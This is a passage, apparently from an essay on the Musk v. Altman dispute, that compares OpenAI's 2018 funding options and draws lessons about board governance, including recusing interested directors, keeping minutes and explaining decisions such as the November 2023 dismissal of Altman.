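| Coin offering | $10 billion hoped for, with no precedent on that scale | Nobody formally, though the founders would answer to a market | Association with fraudulent offerings |
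| Joining Tesla | Whatever Tesla would pay; Musk claimed he could raise $1 billion for it in a week | Musk | A charity working for a carmaker |
| More donations | Tens of millions in Altman's view, hundreds of millions in Brockman's and Sutskever's | The largest donors | Small, unless one donor dominates |
| Shares in a new company | Unknown, and Musk had said it could never obtain enough | Whoever gets the votes | A departure from the nonprofit promise |

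Every option except further donations carried a serious risk to credibility, so Musk's objection couldn't settle the choice by itself. The founders needed to know what access to OpenAI's research was worth to large companies, and they could have asked some, as Altman was doing by March. They could also have asked for less money, a fifth option that the table omits. Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed only a tiny part of the $10 billion in 2018, so the board could have funded one year's work and decided about the rest later.

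Only directors without a stake in any of the options should vote. The others can make their case and answer questions, then leave the room. In January 2018 this rule would have excluded Musk and the three founders he was arguing with, and probably left too few directors to decide. A board in that position should appoint independent directors before it considers a large funding plan, or at least get a written outside opinion. Either step may take a month or two, and OpenAI had time for that.

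The board should then record its decision and reasons, any dissent, and the evidence that would make it reconsider. If a donor has threatened to leave, the minutes should list that as a separate reason, with the amount at stake. A one-page record from mid-January 2018 would have shown whether Musk had agreed to the offering and whether he had been told about a subsidiary. Without one, OpenAI could only assert eight years later that he had, while Musk's lawyers could describe the plan as a secret.

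Musk v. Altman suggests that a board should keep careful minutes, although some lawyers would advise writing down less because an opponent can demand the minutes in a lawsuit. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes, in which he had worried about being dishonest and wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". With few formal records of what the board had decided and why, these notes became some of the most quoted evidence in the case. Careful minutes wouldn't have kept them out of court, but they would have given the judge a better account of the board's reasoning to read alongside them.

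Disinterested directors can also make a decision and then lose the power to enforce it. Musk's lawyers praised the OpenAI board of 2023 because most of its members had no financial stake. That board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, but five days later he was returning and most of the directors were leaving. In his complaint, Musk blames pressure from Microsoft and Altman, though hundreds of employees had also threatened to leave. The directors had given only a brief public explanation, which did not convince the staff and investors whose support they needed. A board that turns down a popular funding plan should be ready to publish its reasons on the day it votes.
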